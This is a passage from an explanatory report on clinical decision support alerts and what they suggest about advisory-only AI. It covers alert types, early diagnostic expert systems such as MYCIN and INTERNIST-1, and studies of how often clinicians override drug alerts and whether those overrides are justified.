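# What decades of clinical decision support alerts reveal about advisory-only AI

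## What is a clinical alert, and what makes an AI system advisory-only?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they make a decision. Hospitals have used it since the 1970s, at first as programs that proposed diagnoses and later as warnings inside the electronic health record, where staff keep a patient's notes, test results and orders. An alert is a CDS message that appears automatically when something in the patient's data or a new order triggers it. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist then decides what to do about it. Many newer AI systems, in medicine and outside it, also give advice and leave the decision to a person.

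*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), takes its rationale for such software from Clement McDonald, an early figure in medical computing. He argued in 1976 that many medical errors come from "limits to man's capabilities as an information processor" rather than from ignorance. Checking each new drug against everything else in a record is rote work that a computer can do quickly and reliably. Such checks were rare in the United States for a long time, and hospitals had built the best-known systems themselves. A 2009 law offered hospitals and doctors incentives to adopt certified electronic records, and its second stage required them to switch on drug interaction and allergy checks. Adoption at nonfederal US acute care hospitals rose from 59 to 97 percent between 2013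 and 2014. Most hospitals now run vendor-developed alerts, which are less tailored to local patients than the early systems were.

### One prescription, from selection to signature

Suppose a 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and once had a bleeding ulcer. Her knee hurts, so her doctor opens the ordering screen and picks ketorolac, a painkiller from the same anti-inflammatory class as ibuprofen. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, a technical guide from the organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records, works through a nearly identical case.

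The record system sends the draft order, with the patient's current medicines and diagnoses, to a program that holds the rules. Under HL7's *CDS Hooks*, the general standard for these exchanges, the program should answer in about half a second with cards that the record system can display. In the guide's sample output, one card names the two drugs and includes an explanation that anti-inflammatories raise the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. It also includes suggestions to cancel the ketorolac or replace it with acetaminophen. Other cards show that the patient takes nothing to protect the stomach and has bled before.

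The doctor can accept a suggestion, which changes the order. The doctor can also ignore the card or dismiss it, with or without giving a reason (for example, that the patient has taken this combination before without trouble). An override is when the doctor keeps the original decision despite the alert.

Designers choose when an alert appears. Most conventional systems check the order when the doctor is ready to sign it. The guide recommends also checking earlier, when the doctor selects the drug, on the ground that advice is easier to use during a decision than after it. This argument about mental effort is plausible, but the guide offers it as an opinion.

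The same order passes through other rules too. *OntoPharma* describes four of the rules in one prescribing alert system. The dose rule multiplies dose by frequency and compares the daily total with a maximum. The interaction rule checks only drugs whose courses overlap in time. The kidney rule uses the most recent filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys clear the blood. The allergy rule searches the patient's history for the drug or its whole class. The dose, interaction and kidney rules leave out any medicine that the doctor prescribes "as needed". If the woman's doctor ordered ketorolac that way, those three rules would produce no warning, although the tablet and the danger would be the same.

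### Kinds of alert

Rules of this sort produce most of the alerts that researchers have studied. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts at the point of prescribing. Drug interactions, dose ranges and laboratory results each featured in 25 of them, allergies in seven and duplicate orders in five. Hospitals also use alerts unrelated to new prescriptions, and the table includes two.

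| Alert type | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | Two drugs that can do harm together | Ketorolac for a patient on warfarin |
| Allergy | A drug or drug class on the patient's allergy list | Penicillin for a patient with a past reaction to it |
| Dose | A daily total outside the usual range | Twice the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen |
| Duplicate | An order that repeats an active one | A second request for the same blood test |
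| Kidney function | A drug or dose that this patient's kidneys may not clear | A standard dose for a patient with a low filtration rate |
| Preventive-care reminder | A test, vaccine or screening that is due | A diabetic patient with no recent blood sugar test |
| Deterioration warning | Measurements that suggest the patient is getting worse | Falling oxygen levels with a rising heart rate |

An allergy alert matches one entry in the patient's record to another, while a deterioration warning is a prediction that can be wrong even when every entry is right.

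Alerts also differ in how hard they are to get past. An interruptive alert requires a response before work can continue, while a passive one only appears on the screen. Of the 69 studies, 56 tested interruptive alerts and only four tested passive ones alone, so the research on prescribing alerts is mostly about interruptive ones. An interruptive alert can be a soft stop, which the clinician can dismiss alone, sometimes with one click and sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician changes it or contacts someone else. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of calling a pharmacist or a medical specialist.

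Authors define these terms differently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software for back and neck conditions, counts an alert as passive if the user only has to acknowledge it. Bell and colleagues would classify the same alert as interruptive. Two studies of "passive alerts" may therefore have tested quite different kinds of alert.

The usual advice is to match the interruption to the danger. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US patient safety website, recommends sorting alerts by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt. Alerts that are harder to override are also risky, because the rule may be wrong for the patient. In a review, Bell and colleagues describe a trial of a nearly hard stop against ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. The researchers ended the trial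 early after some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others were accidentally taken off warfarin, though the review classes these consequences as not detrimental.

### Accuracy, acceptance and override

Three measures describe how accurate an alert is. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger the alert. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that don't trigger it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Doctors mostly experience PPV, since the problems a rule misses produce no alert. PPV also depends on how common the problem is, so a rule with good sensitivity and specificity can still produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare.

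In the evidence AHRQ reviewed, the positive predictive value (PPV) of medication alerts varied tenfold with the type of alert and the setting, and it was higher when the rules used data about the individual patient. For example, according to PSNet, an alert about drugs that damage the kidneys could be limited to patients whose test results show they are at high risk.

All three measures require someone to decide what a "real problem" is, and hospital staff disagree about it. Warfarin and ketorolac do interact, but a doctor who already knows this and has arranged extra blood tests gains nothing from the warning. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found this disagreement in interviews. Administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events.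 The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment, improve outcomes and have high acceptance.

Acceptance and override rates measure doctors' behaviour, and they are easier to count than accuracy because the software logs each response. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback definitions* allows two outcomes for a card, "accepted" and "overridden", so a considered refusal and a reflexive click are recorded the same way. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended" among the most common reasons doctors give for overriding interaction alerts. A doctor who keeps the prescription and orders the extra monitoring has overridden the alert but followed much of its advice. A very high override rate, such as the 98.9 percent for allergy alerts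 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, is therefore not in itself an error rate. Researchers call an override appropriate when expert reviewers judge it clinically justified.

### Who decides and who acts

An advisory-only AI system can recommend or warn but cannot act. A person makes the decision and carries it out. This definition limits only the system's authority, so even a very capable system can be advisory-only.

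A diagnostic program that a doctor consults is the clearest example of an advisory-only system. The doctor types in the findings, the program returns a list of possible diseases, and nothing further happens unless the doctor acts. A pop-up alert arrives unasked, but the doctor still decides and acts, even if acting takes one click on a suggested order. A hard stop goes beyond advice by giving the software some of the doctor's authority. The software cannot prescribe anything, but it can hold up a prescription until a second person agrees.

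A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read free-text notes and write advice in ordinary language. It might find a nurse's note that the woman on warfarin has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, even though no coded field in her record mentions them. It could then send the doctor a message explaining its reasons. The LLM uses far more of the record than an interaction rule does, and its advice may be much better. But if it can only send the message, it has the same authority as the pop-up.

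The fourth system calculates a patient's risk of collapse and automatically pages the hospital's emergency response team. The team still chooses the treatment, but no person decides whether to call them, so the system is not advisory-only. It would be if it sent the same score to a nurse who chose whether to call. Systems that act unprompted are becoming more common. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) lists AI that starts actions and triages information without a direct prompt among the developments that set the present period apart.

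US law uses a different test. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains which decision software is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Drug interaction and allergy warnings, duplicate notices and preventive-care reminders can qualify for this exclusion. Alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or for deterioration cannot, even if a doctor makes every decision, partly because an urgent case leaves too little time for review. Similarly, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. Under the guidance, whether advice is safe to leave to a person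 depends partly on whether that person has time to think, a factor that a definition based on authority alone leaves out.

### The safety argument and what it assumes

People who want AI to stay advisory usually reason that a competent person will catch the system's errors and use its good advice, and so do at least as well with the system as without it. In 2009, Charles Friedman named a version of this claim the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics: a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. Payne and colleagues hold that this remains true and extend it to whole health systems, but their article is a viewpoint without data, and they list overreliance and loss of skill among the risks. Despite its name, the theorem is an empirical claim, and it can fail for a particular system and group of users.

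This argument is also in tension with McDonald's. McDonald wanted computers to check doctors because human attention is limited and errors are certain to occur. The safety argument relies on doctors with the same limits to check the computer. Both can be right if people are good at judging a specific warning and bad at remembering every possible one, but that needs evidence. The FDA guidance does not settle the question, because the legal test is whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the basis of what they read, not how often they do so.

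The argument rests on four assumptions that evidence can test. The first is that the person notices the advice. The woman's doctor, for example, has to read the card about bleeding, not just close it. Alert fatigue, a drop in attention caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones, would undermine this assumption, and it could reduce attention to important warnings as well as trivial ones.

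Next, the person has to judge the advice well. A doctor can reject a correct warning or follow a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong. Relying on the absence of an alert is harder to guard against. A doctor who orders ketorolac "as needed" under OntoPharma's rules sees no alert and may assume the order was checked and found safe, even though the rule did not cover it. Studies of judgment need an assessment of the advice that is independent of both the system and the doctor, which override counts don't provide.

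The skill to judge also has to last. Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after working with a system's help. A doctor who has always had alerts for the interaction between warfarin and ketorolac may be less likely to spot it without one. To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure unaided performance after people have grown used to the system, and a short trial may end before any decline appears.

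Finally, the person needs a reason to act on that judgment and the authority to do so. The person who sees the alert is often not the one in charge. In teaching hospitals, a trainee may select the drug and a senior doctor may sign the order. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* notes that trainees and advanced practice providers often bear the burden of entering orders and receiving alerts. Another sample alert in the HL7 guide, for the heart drug digoxin with the immune suppressant cyclosporine, suggests contacting whoever prescribed the digoxin. That may be sound advice, but it takes a phone call during a busy shift, while an override may take a click. Fear of blame also matters, and not only for clinicians. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary that found developers reluctant to remove alerts in case a patient came to harm without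 one.

The harm depends on which assumption fails. If the doctor ignores a correct warning, the woman is roughly as well off as she would have been without the software, but if a wrong warning leads the doctor to stop a drug the woman needs, the software has made her worse off. Lost skill is harder to detect by comparing care with and without the software, because it also worsens the doctor's unassisted performance, which is the baseline for the comparison.

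## Why did good advice from early expert systems go unused?

The first decision support programs gave advice only when a doctor consulted them. People called them expert systems because they applied specialist knowledge to one case at a time. The best known were a program for abdominal pain from the University of Leeds, MYCIN from Stanford University and INTERNIST-1 from the University of Pittsburgh. All three did well enough in early tests to attract wide interest. Yet Miller (1994) conceded in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that after years of research and millions of dollars, no single diagnostic system was in widespread use.

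### How the programs reached their advice

F. T. de Dombal and colleagues developed the Leeds program around 1970 to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. The doctor filled in a form about the patient's symptoms and examination, and someone entered it into the computer. The program then applied Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. It started from how common each of seven conditions was among patients with such pain, then raised the probability of the conditions in which this patient's findings were frequent and lowered the probability of the others. It printed a probability for each condition, and the most probable one counted as the computer's diagnosis.

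MYCIN advised on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It used if-then rules, each with a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the "if" part supports the conclusion. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on MYCIN's design, calls this pairing of rules and numbers the system's key insight. For instance, a week of headache before admission counted as evidence for meningitis caused by tuberculosis. The doctor typed answers to a series of questions, as *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows. The program worked out which organisms were likely, chose drugs to cover them and checked for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug. It could also justify its choice if the doctor asked.

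INTERNIST-1 was far broader, since its developers wanted it to cover the whole of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years to build. Three kinds of number drove the scoring:

- Evoking strength (0 to 5) is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease.
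- Frequency (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import (1 to 5) is how badly a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease.

The program used these numbers to score each disease. It added points for findings the disease explained, based on their evoking strength. It subtracted points for expected findings the patient did not have, based on their frequency, and for findings the disease could not explain, based on their import. Findings that nobody had checked did not affect the score.

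The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, is detailed enough for a reader to score an invented patient by hand. All the values used come from the profile except the import value for the swollen joint, which is assumed.

| Finding | Value in the program | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Long history of alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tender right upper abdomen | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
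| Bilirubin (a yellow bile pigment) in the urine | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| No fever, though most patients have one | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Swollen joint, which the disease does not explain | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

A score of 9 was meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other diseases that could explain the same findings. The program settled on the highest-scoring disease only if it led by at least 90 points. Otherwise it asked more questions, first about the patient's history, then about examination findings and laboratory tests. If a liver biopsy then showed a certain pattern of white blood cells, a finding with an evoking strength of 3, alcoholic hepatitis would gain another 20 points.

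The example also contains a flaw that Miller and colleagues acknowledged. Jaundice and bilirubin in the urine are two signs of the same excess pigment, but the program added points for both. Counting related findings separately pushed the program too far towards the most common explanation.

### How good was the advice?

De Dombal's group tested the Leeds program in 1971 on 304 patients who came into a surgical unit with sudden abdominal pain. They entered the findings the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, recorded on first seeing each patient, and they kept the results from the surgical team. The program's top diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8 percent of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent, even though that doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. Senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have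 no specific disease, while the program made the same mistake in six. The program missed one of the 85 real cases of appendicitis.

This was a strong result, but the program was running at the hospital where its developers worked. No doctor saw its advice, so the test measured the program's accuracy but not whether the advice would change anyone's mind.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with human prescribers more carefully, using ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65 percent of ratings, compared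 with an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty specialists and 30 percent for the student.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study better supports the claim that it was as good as the specialists than the claim that it was superior. The experts also disagreed with each other a good deal, so even excellent advice would have seemed wrong to many competent doctors. In one case, four experts prescribed the same single drug as MYCIN, while the other four wanted two drugs and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

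INTERNIST-1 did less well. Miller and colleagues ran it on 19 notoriously hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, with 43 major diagnoses in total. The program found 25, including those it offered only tentatively. The doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The researchers had excluded another 23 cases because each had a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base. They concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not represent the order in which symptoms had appeared or take back a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

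Only the Leeds program went on to a large trial in which doctors saw the advice. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports the results from eight English hospitals and more than 250 doctors. The trial compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was installed with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before and 65.3 percent after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent, and surgeons performed far fewer unnecessary operations. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

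Four of the hospitals divided their doctors into groups to measure how much of this improvement was due to the computer's advice. Doctors who used only the structured paper form improved from 45.7 to 56.7 percent, while those who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came with the paper form, which made doctors collect the same information every time. Adams and colleagues warned against attributing the whole gain to the computer, since the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to work more carefully.

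The trial doesn't show whether the doctors' accuracy would have fallen back without the program. Adams and colleagues compared a period before the program was introduced with a period when doctors used it, but they never withdrew it. A third period without the program would have shown whether doctors had learned from it or were relying on it, a question that later research on skill loss addresses.

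A Scottish study of the same kind of program found the opposite. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested one on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, compared with 65 percent for the doctors. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

The two results can be reconciled. Sutton's doctors did about as well unaided as the English doctors did with help, so the program may have had less to add. Sutton also tested the program against the doctors, whereas Adams and colleagues measured doctors who were using it. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still help if it makes different mistakes. Even so, the 91.8 percent accuracy from 1971 was not repeated at other hospitals. In the English trial, the program's top diagnosis was right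 in 68.2 percent of the cases in which doctors used it. Adams and colleagues note that the original study had relied on registrars and theirs on more junior doctors, and the program's accuracy was limited by the findings it was given.

The advice was good in some places and for some users. Doctors did not take it up partly because it was less reliable than the early headlines suggested.

### What kept doctors away?

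The most basic reason two of the systems went unused is that almost nobody could use them. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that MYCIN ran only in a research setting and needed more evaluation before routine use. INTERNIST-1 ran on a shared computer at Stanford. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, only people with an account there could run a case directly, and getting an account required a federal research grant. The lack of use therefore doesn't show that doctors without access rejected these programs. Access still mattered once computers were common. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, cites a study of junior doctors in pediatrics by Ramnarayan and colleagues, who called removing barriers to computer access crucial.

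The best-supported explanation is that the systems took too long to use. Miller reports that a single INTERNIST-1 case took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program worked through its questions. The Leeds program was much quicker, but time was still the main complaint. Of the 76 users who answered a survey after the English trial, 30.3 percent said it was time-consuming when they were busy. The slow computers of the day caused part of the delay.

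The usage figures from that trial also show how poorly the program fitted into a doctor's shift. The trial gave doctors access to the computer's analysis in 7,757 cases and encouraged them to use it. They ran the program themselves in 3,451 of these cases (44.5 percent), and a research assistant ran it in another 2,298. Without the assistant, use would probably have been well below the three quarters that the trial achieved, and an ordinary hospital had no one whose job was to operate the computer.

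Narrow scope is a weaker explanation. It limited MYCIN, which covered blood infections and meningitis, because a doctor might go weeks without a suitable patient. But INTERNIST-1 covered an estimated 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and doctors did not use it either. The Leeds program handled only abdominal pain and was the most heavily used of the three. Abdominal pain is common, and nearly all patients with it fell under one of the program's seven headings. Use seems to have depended on whether a program covered a problem that came up every day.

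These studies give little support to the popular story that doctors resented being told what to do by a machine. Only four of the 76 survey respondents disapproved of the Leeds program on principle, and 94.3 percent wanted a modified version more widely available. The respondents had taken part in a trial and chosen to reply, so these figures overstate doctors' approval of the program. Adams and colleagues also mention a few hostile doctors who ignored it. Still, far more respondents complained about time (a third) than about the idea.

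There is even less evidence on whether liability discouraged use. In 1979, Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions, along with cost and acceptability to doctors. None of these evaluations measured whether fear of a lawsuit deterred anyone from using the programs. Malpractice law might have mattered more if the programs had reached routine use, but most did not.

### The "Greek Oracle" and its replacement

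Miller and Masarie, who had both worked on INTERNIST-1, came to think that its whole approach was wrong. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that early developers had built their systems on an overambitious model of diagnostic help, and that this had contributed to the poor uptake. In the oracle model, the doctor supplies the data for the entire case, then waits while the program does the reasoning and delivers a verdict.

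Miller pointed out that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets difficult. A doctor who is stuck usually has a specific question, such as whether one disease could account for a strange test result. A diagnostic system designed as an oracle can't answer that question without first spending an hour repeating all the work the doctor has already done. It also can't use what the doctor knows about the patient but hasn't typed in.

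Miller and Masarie responded with Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which put the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base on an ordinary personal computer. Doctors could look up the findings of a disease in seconds, or enter a few worrying findings and get a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In Miller's example, fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count produce 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves ranked first.

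The biggest departure from the oracle was a critiquing function, which left the doctor in charge of the reasoning. The doctor proposes a diagnosis first, and the program comments on it. It lists which of the patient's findings the diagnosis explains, which expected findings are absent, and which findings are worth checking next. A doctor who suspects alcoholic hepatitis in the invented patient above would immediately see that the expected fever is missing and could judge how much that matters.

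QMR helps test whether doctors ignored expert systems because they took too long to use, since it cut a consultation from more than an hour to between a few seconds and a few minutes. A company marketed it in the 1990s, but sales faltered and it is no longer sold. Miller hypothesizes that buyers got too little training. When the team demonstrated QMR to physicians, even very capable ones could not use it productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to sit down with an experienced user and work on problems of their own. Miller's explanation is plausible, though he helped write the program and had reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

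Both the oracle and the critic give advice only when the doctor asks, and doctors ask when they feel unsure. Neither speed nor training would fix this problem. In the English trial, some doctors skipped the computer because they thought the diagnosis was obvious. They were often right, since adding those cases back raised the program's accuracy to over 70 percent. But a doctor who is confident and mistaken has no reason to consult anything. In the 1971 Leeds study, senior doctors initially classified six patients who had appendicitis as having non-specific pain, and all six waited more than eight hours for surgery. A second opinion could have helped such patients most, but their doctors might well not have asked for one.

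### From consultation to alert

The alternative was to put the decision rules in the system that already held the patient's data. The best-known early example is HELP, a hospital information system that Homer Warner and colleagues developed at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, Utah. When the laboratory filed a result or the pharmacy entered a drug, the new entry could set off a rule without anyone having to suspect a problem, walk to a terminal or type in a history. For example, a low potassium result could trigger a warning if the patient was taking digoxin, because the drug is more dangerous when potassium is low.

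This was the routine checking that McDonald had called for in 1976, and it left out much of what the expert systems had tried to do. INTERNIST-1 weighed dozens of findings against hundreds of diseases. Many of those findings came from conversation and physical examination, and records seldom held them in a form a computer could use. Drug orders and laboratory results were already coded, so the embedded rules dealt mostly with those, and each usually compared two or three facts. In a 1994 review, Miller called the usual complaint about unused diagnostic systems misleading, since many simple ones had by then become ubiquitous.

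Embedding the advice in software doctors already used removed the best-documented obstacles. The data were already in the computer, the advice appeared on a screen the doctor had open, and it reached doctors who were sure of themselves as well as those who had doubts.

Putting rules inside the record also removed the limit on how much advice a doctor could receive. The 1971 Leeds trial produced about one diagnosis a day, and a program that takes an hour per case can't overwhelm anyone. A rule inside the record runs on every order. Suppose a hospital's doctors sign 5,000 drug orders a day and one in 20 sets off a warning. They would be interrupted 250 times a day, or more than 90,000 times a year, and each new rule would add to that. Only doctors who wanted an answer had to spend time consulting an expert system, but alerts also take time from the many doctors who don't need the advice and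 have to read and dismiss it.

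## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they wrong to?

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see, and in most studies expert reviewers agreed with more than half of the overrides they checked. The share of mistaken overrides varies too much by hospital and alert type for a single error rate to describe it.

### Override rates since 2006

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The main exception was serious overdose warnings, which doctors overrode about a quarter of the time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, reported a range of 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The two reviews share some early studies, so their ranges are not fully independent.

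More recent data look similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

Single-hospital figures from the 2020s vary even more. The 98.9 percent rate for allergy alerts comes from an Alabama hospital whose system produced 101,492 of them in 2023. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

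Clinicians override some alerts far less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 34 to 40 percent of these warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. The rate was 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4 percent when the patient had not.

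These figures show no sign of a general fall in override rates since 2006. A general rise is harder to rule out, because the figures come from different hospitals and alerts. Following one system over time would be a better test. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite one such study, in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50 to 75 percent in five years.

### Two hospitals with the same override rate

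Suppose two hospitals each show their doctors 1,000 alerts, and doctors at both override 900. Reviewers judge 95 percent of the overrides appropriate at the first hospital and 60 percent at the second. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90 percent, but the first has 45 inappropriate overrides and the second has 360.

A low override rate doesn't guarantee safety either. If doctors at another hospital overrode only 100 of 1,000 alerts but were wrong to override 60 of those, they would make more mistakes than doctors at the first hospital.

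The example also shows how many useful alerts doctors missed, if we assume that all 100 accepted alerts at each of the first two hospitals were correct. The first hospital then had 145 alerts that called for a change, and its doctors overrode 45 of them, or 31 percent. At the second hospital, doctors overrode 360 of 460, or 78 percent. Doctors may therefore miss nearly a third of the alerts that call for a change even when 95 percent of their overrides are appropriate.

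To calculate the share of correct alerts that clinicians override, reviewers must check accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. In most studies, they check only the overridden ones. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite one exception, a study of dose alerts for patients with kidney problems, in which doctors overrode 68 percent of all alerts and 48 percent of the correct ones.

### How reviewers judge an override

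Researchers usually write criteria for when overriding each type of alert is appropriate, based on guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of doctors and pharmacists. A reviewer then reads the patient records for a sample of overrides and applies the criteria. In one intensive care study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, for example, an override could count as appropriate if the patient had already taken the drug at home without a bad reaction. A second reviewer often judges the same cases independently, and the two discuss any disagreement or ask a third person to settle it.

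Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the 2020 review, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which is high for medical judgments. The experts who rated MYCIN's prescriptions had no such detailed criteria, and they disagreed a good deal.

High agreement shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria were right. Two pharmacists using the same list of forbidden drug pairs will agree about a patient even if the list is too strict.

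### Which overrides are mistaken?

Across the studies in the 2020 review, reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. Much of this variation is due to the type of alert. The table shows the lowest and highest result for each type, from the review's study-by-study data. A few ranges in the review's summary don't match those data. For instance, the summary gives 63.4 percent as the lowest figure for appropriate allergy overrides, but the study-by-study data list it as an override rate.

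| Alert type | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate order | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies by alert type within a single study, so differences between hospitals and reviewers can't explain all of the variation. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged 53 percent of overrides appropriate on average, but the share was 92 percent for allergy alerts and 12 percent for kidney advice.

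Allergy alerts are often wrong about the patient. In the Alabama data, only 9.7 percent involved the same drug listed as an allergy in the record, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress many of these alerts, but they presumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it. Some of those earlier doses may also have followed careless overrides.

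The 0 percent figure for interaction alerts comes from a study with an unusual sample, which included only overrides where the prescriber had chosen "inaccurate warning" as the reason. Without that study, the range for interactions is still 12 to 84 percent.

The share of overrides judged appropriate depends as much on the quality of the alerts as on the doctors' judgment, as kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital show. When the hospital ran its own record system, reviewers judged 27 percent of kidney overrides in intensive care appropriate. After it moved to a commercial system, the figure was 87.5 percent. Better judgment by doctors is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The hospital had tailored its old kidney alerts closely to each patient, so a doctor who overrode one was often wrong. In the new system, about half of the kidney overrides involved alerts for potassium and magnesium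 supplements. The old system had no such alerts, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant.

*Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) also found that the commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reported that clinicians at the same hospital had overridden all 42,195 kidney alerts in a later check covering 2017 and 2018. A rise in the share of appropriate overrides can therefore mean the alerts have got worse.

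Good alerts can have a low rate of appropriate overrides. In the commercial system, clinicians overrode only 2.3 percent of the warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers judged only 14.3 percent of those overrides appropriate, but that rate comes from a sample of just 21.

### Did doctors do what they said they would?

Many overrides count as appropriate because the doctor promises to take some other precaution. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether doctors did so. They studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where earlier work had removed many false alarms from the drug interaction rules. The alerts warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury. A prescriber could cancel the order, or override the alert after choosing a reason from a short list.

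The system produced 24,849 of these alerts between 2009 and 2011, and prescribers accepted 40 percent. The researchers then sampled 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the results can't be applied to all 1,718 prescribers in the practices.

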